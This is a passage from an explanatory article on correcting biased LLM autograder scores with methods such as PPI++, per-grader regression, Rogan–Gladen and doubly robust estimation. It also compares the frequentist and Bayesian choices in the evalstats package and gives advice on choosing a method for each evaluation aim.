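PPI++ correctly identified the better model but overestimated its lead. Much of the overestimate may come from the random split of the questions. When an autograder is this poor, PPI++ relies almost entirely on the labelled third, which may have favoured Gemma by chance.

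A regression with one severity per grader has the same problem. Compared with the answer key, Mistral Large was 0.34 log-odds too harsh on Gemma and 0.62 too lenient on Qwen. Gemma's true lead over Qwen was 0.25 log-odds, but its lead in the autograder's scores was −0.72, and changing the severity term does not alter that gap. If the analyst estimated severity from Qwen's labels alone, the regression would wrongly put Gemma about 16 percentage points behind. This is about half the Rogan–Gladen error, because the regression doesn't divide by J.

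Fixing this regression requires correct labels for both models and a term for each pairing of autograder and model. The additive fit, which lacks those terms, would still estimate the lead at about −0.45 even if a third of the questions had correct labels that showed the true lead, because the autograder's scores outnumber the labels.

With that term, the autograder's bias can take any value for each model, so its average scores contain no information about which model is better, and the estimate depends on the human labels alone. The autograder can still help if the regression links the human and autograder scores for the same response, through a response term or separate error rates for each model. PPI++ uses this link automatically when it chooses λ.

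Fiedler recommends reporting each model's J and the difference between the two, but even if the interval for that difference includes zero, the models can't necessarily share a correction safely. On mathematics questions, the interval ran from −0.25 to 0.02. The models were almost exactly equal, yet the shared correction put Gemma behind by 8.9 points, with an interval from −15.6 to −3.0.

### When the human sample is not random

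PPI's main assumption often fails too. Raters may skip disturbing material, and crowdworkers may be younger than the people who will use the model. Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, propose a correction with two parts:

estimate = average predicted human rating in the target population + weighted average of (human rating − predicted rating) in the sample

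A machine learning model makes the predictions from the response, the rater's characteristics and an autograder's rating. The autograder is prompted to answer as a person with those characteristics. The weights give more influence to the kinds of rater and response that the sample under-represents. The method is called doubly robust because the estimate is reliable if either the predictions or the weights are good enough.

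Guerdan and colleagues tested 95% intervals on deliberately unrepresentative samples from two collections of chatbot conversations. RePPI is a more flexible relative of PPI++:

| Method | Coverage on PRISM | Coverage on DICES |
|---|---|---|
| PPI++ | 0% | 1% |
| RePPI | 66% | 40% |
| Doubly robust | 93% | 86% |

DICES has real human ratings, while GPT-5 generated the "human" ratings for PRISM. Coverage of 86% is a large improvement but still below the nominal 95%. The method also assumes that the recorded characteristics explain any difference between the sample and the target population. If people who skip a disturbing conversation would have judged it more harshly than similar people who stay, neither part of the formula can correct for that difference.

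A similar approach is to include the raters' characteristics in a Bayesian regression and average its predictions over the target population. Partial pooling helps with small groups of raters. But the regression has no second part to correct the estimate if its predictions are wrong.

### Why evalstats is mostly frequentist

Arawjo's software package, evalstats, chooses statistical methods for small evaluations and corrects autograder scores with PPI++. Arawjo warns that high agreement with people is not a reason to skip the correction. In one demonstration, six autograders scored 860 student essays on four topics. Their average scores showed "substantial agreement" with human raters (a weighted kappa of 0.66). A standard test on the autograders' scores found a significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002), but the complete human scores showed no significant difference (p = 0.47). After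 correction with 30 human labels per topic, the difference in the autograders' scores was no longer significant (p = 0.31).

Arawjo gives several reasons for preferring frequentist methods. Priors can be hard for users to choose, many Bayesian methods need more computation, and some of the Bayesian intervals tested were too conservative. Many researchers also expect p-values and confidence intervals.

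The package's own simulations are more favourable to Bayesian methods than this suggests. For differences between paired rubric scores, the package defaults to a Bayesian interval. For a single pass rate, the Bayesian Jeffreys interval scored slightly better than the frequentist Wilson interval on simulated data and slightly worse on real data, and Arawjo chose Wilson for consistency. But for paired pass-or-fail scores, a frequentist interval had better worst-case coverage than the Bayesian method from Bowyer and colleagues. These tests cover intervals for averages and differences, so they don't show how well a Bayesian regression estimates grader bias.

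A Bayesian could reply that choosing priors is manageable here. An evaluator can say whether an autograder probably catches more than half of harmful responses, and can check whether a different prior changes the answer. Fitting a few thousand scores usually takes minutes, which is little compared with the effort of collecting human labels. A regression can also handle designs that evalstats cannot yet correct, because the PPI correction in evalstats allows only one factor, such as the model, and does not work with repeated runs. Arawjo lists ordinal regression and mixed models as future work.

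The strongest argument for PPI++ is that it doesn't need a correct description of the autograder's errors, which a Bayesian regression does need unless it can reproduce any pattern of errors.

### Choosing by aim

PPI++ is the best default for estimating a single average accurately if people can label a random sample of the model's responses. Arawjo suggests at least 30 labels, but measuring rare harms requires far more. If 1% of a model's responses are harmful, a random sample of 30 has a 74% chance of containing none of them. Rogan–Gladen makes sense mainly when new labels are impossible to get and there is good evidence that the autograder's error rates on an earlier model also apply to the new one.

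To compare two models, people should label responses from both, preferably to the same questions so that differences in difficulty cancel. PPI++ can then correct the autograder's scores for each model separately. A Bayesian regression is more attractive when there are many models and few labels for each, because it can partially pool the autograder's error rates across models instead of assuming that they are all equal or all unrelated. It can also combine scores from several graders and estimate the probability that each model is the best.

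A regression is the natural choice for diagnosing the graders. In the essay demonstration, PPI removed the false difference between topics but did not identify its source. The autograders had mainly overrated essays on one topic, by 0.15 points on a five-point scale. A regression with a term for each topic and grader type could estimate that error and show whether length or style accounts for it.

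A team can also combine the two methods. PPI++ accepts predictions from any source, so it can use the regression's predicted human scores instead of the autograder's raw scores. If the team fits the regression on one set of human labels and applies PPI++ with another, a poor regression widens the final interval but does not bias the average.
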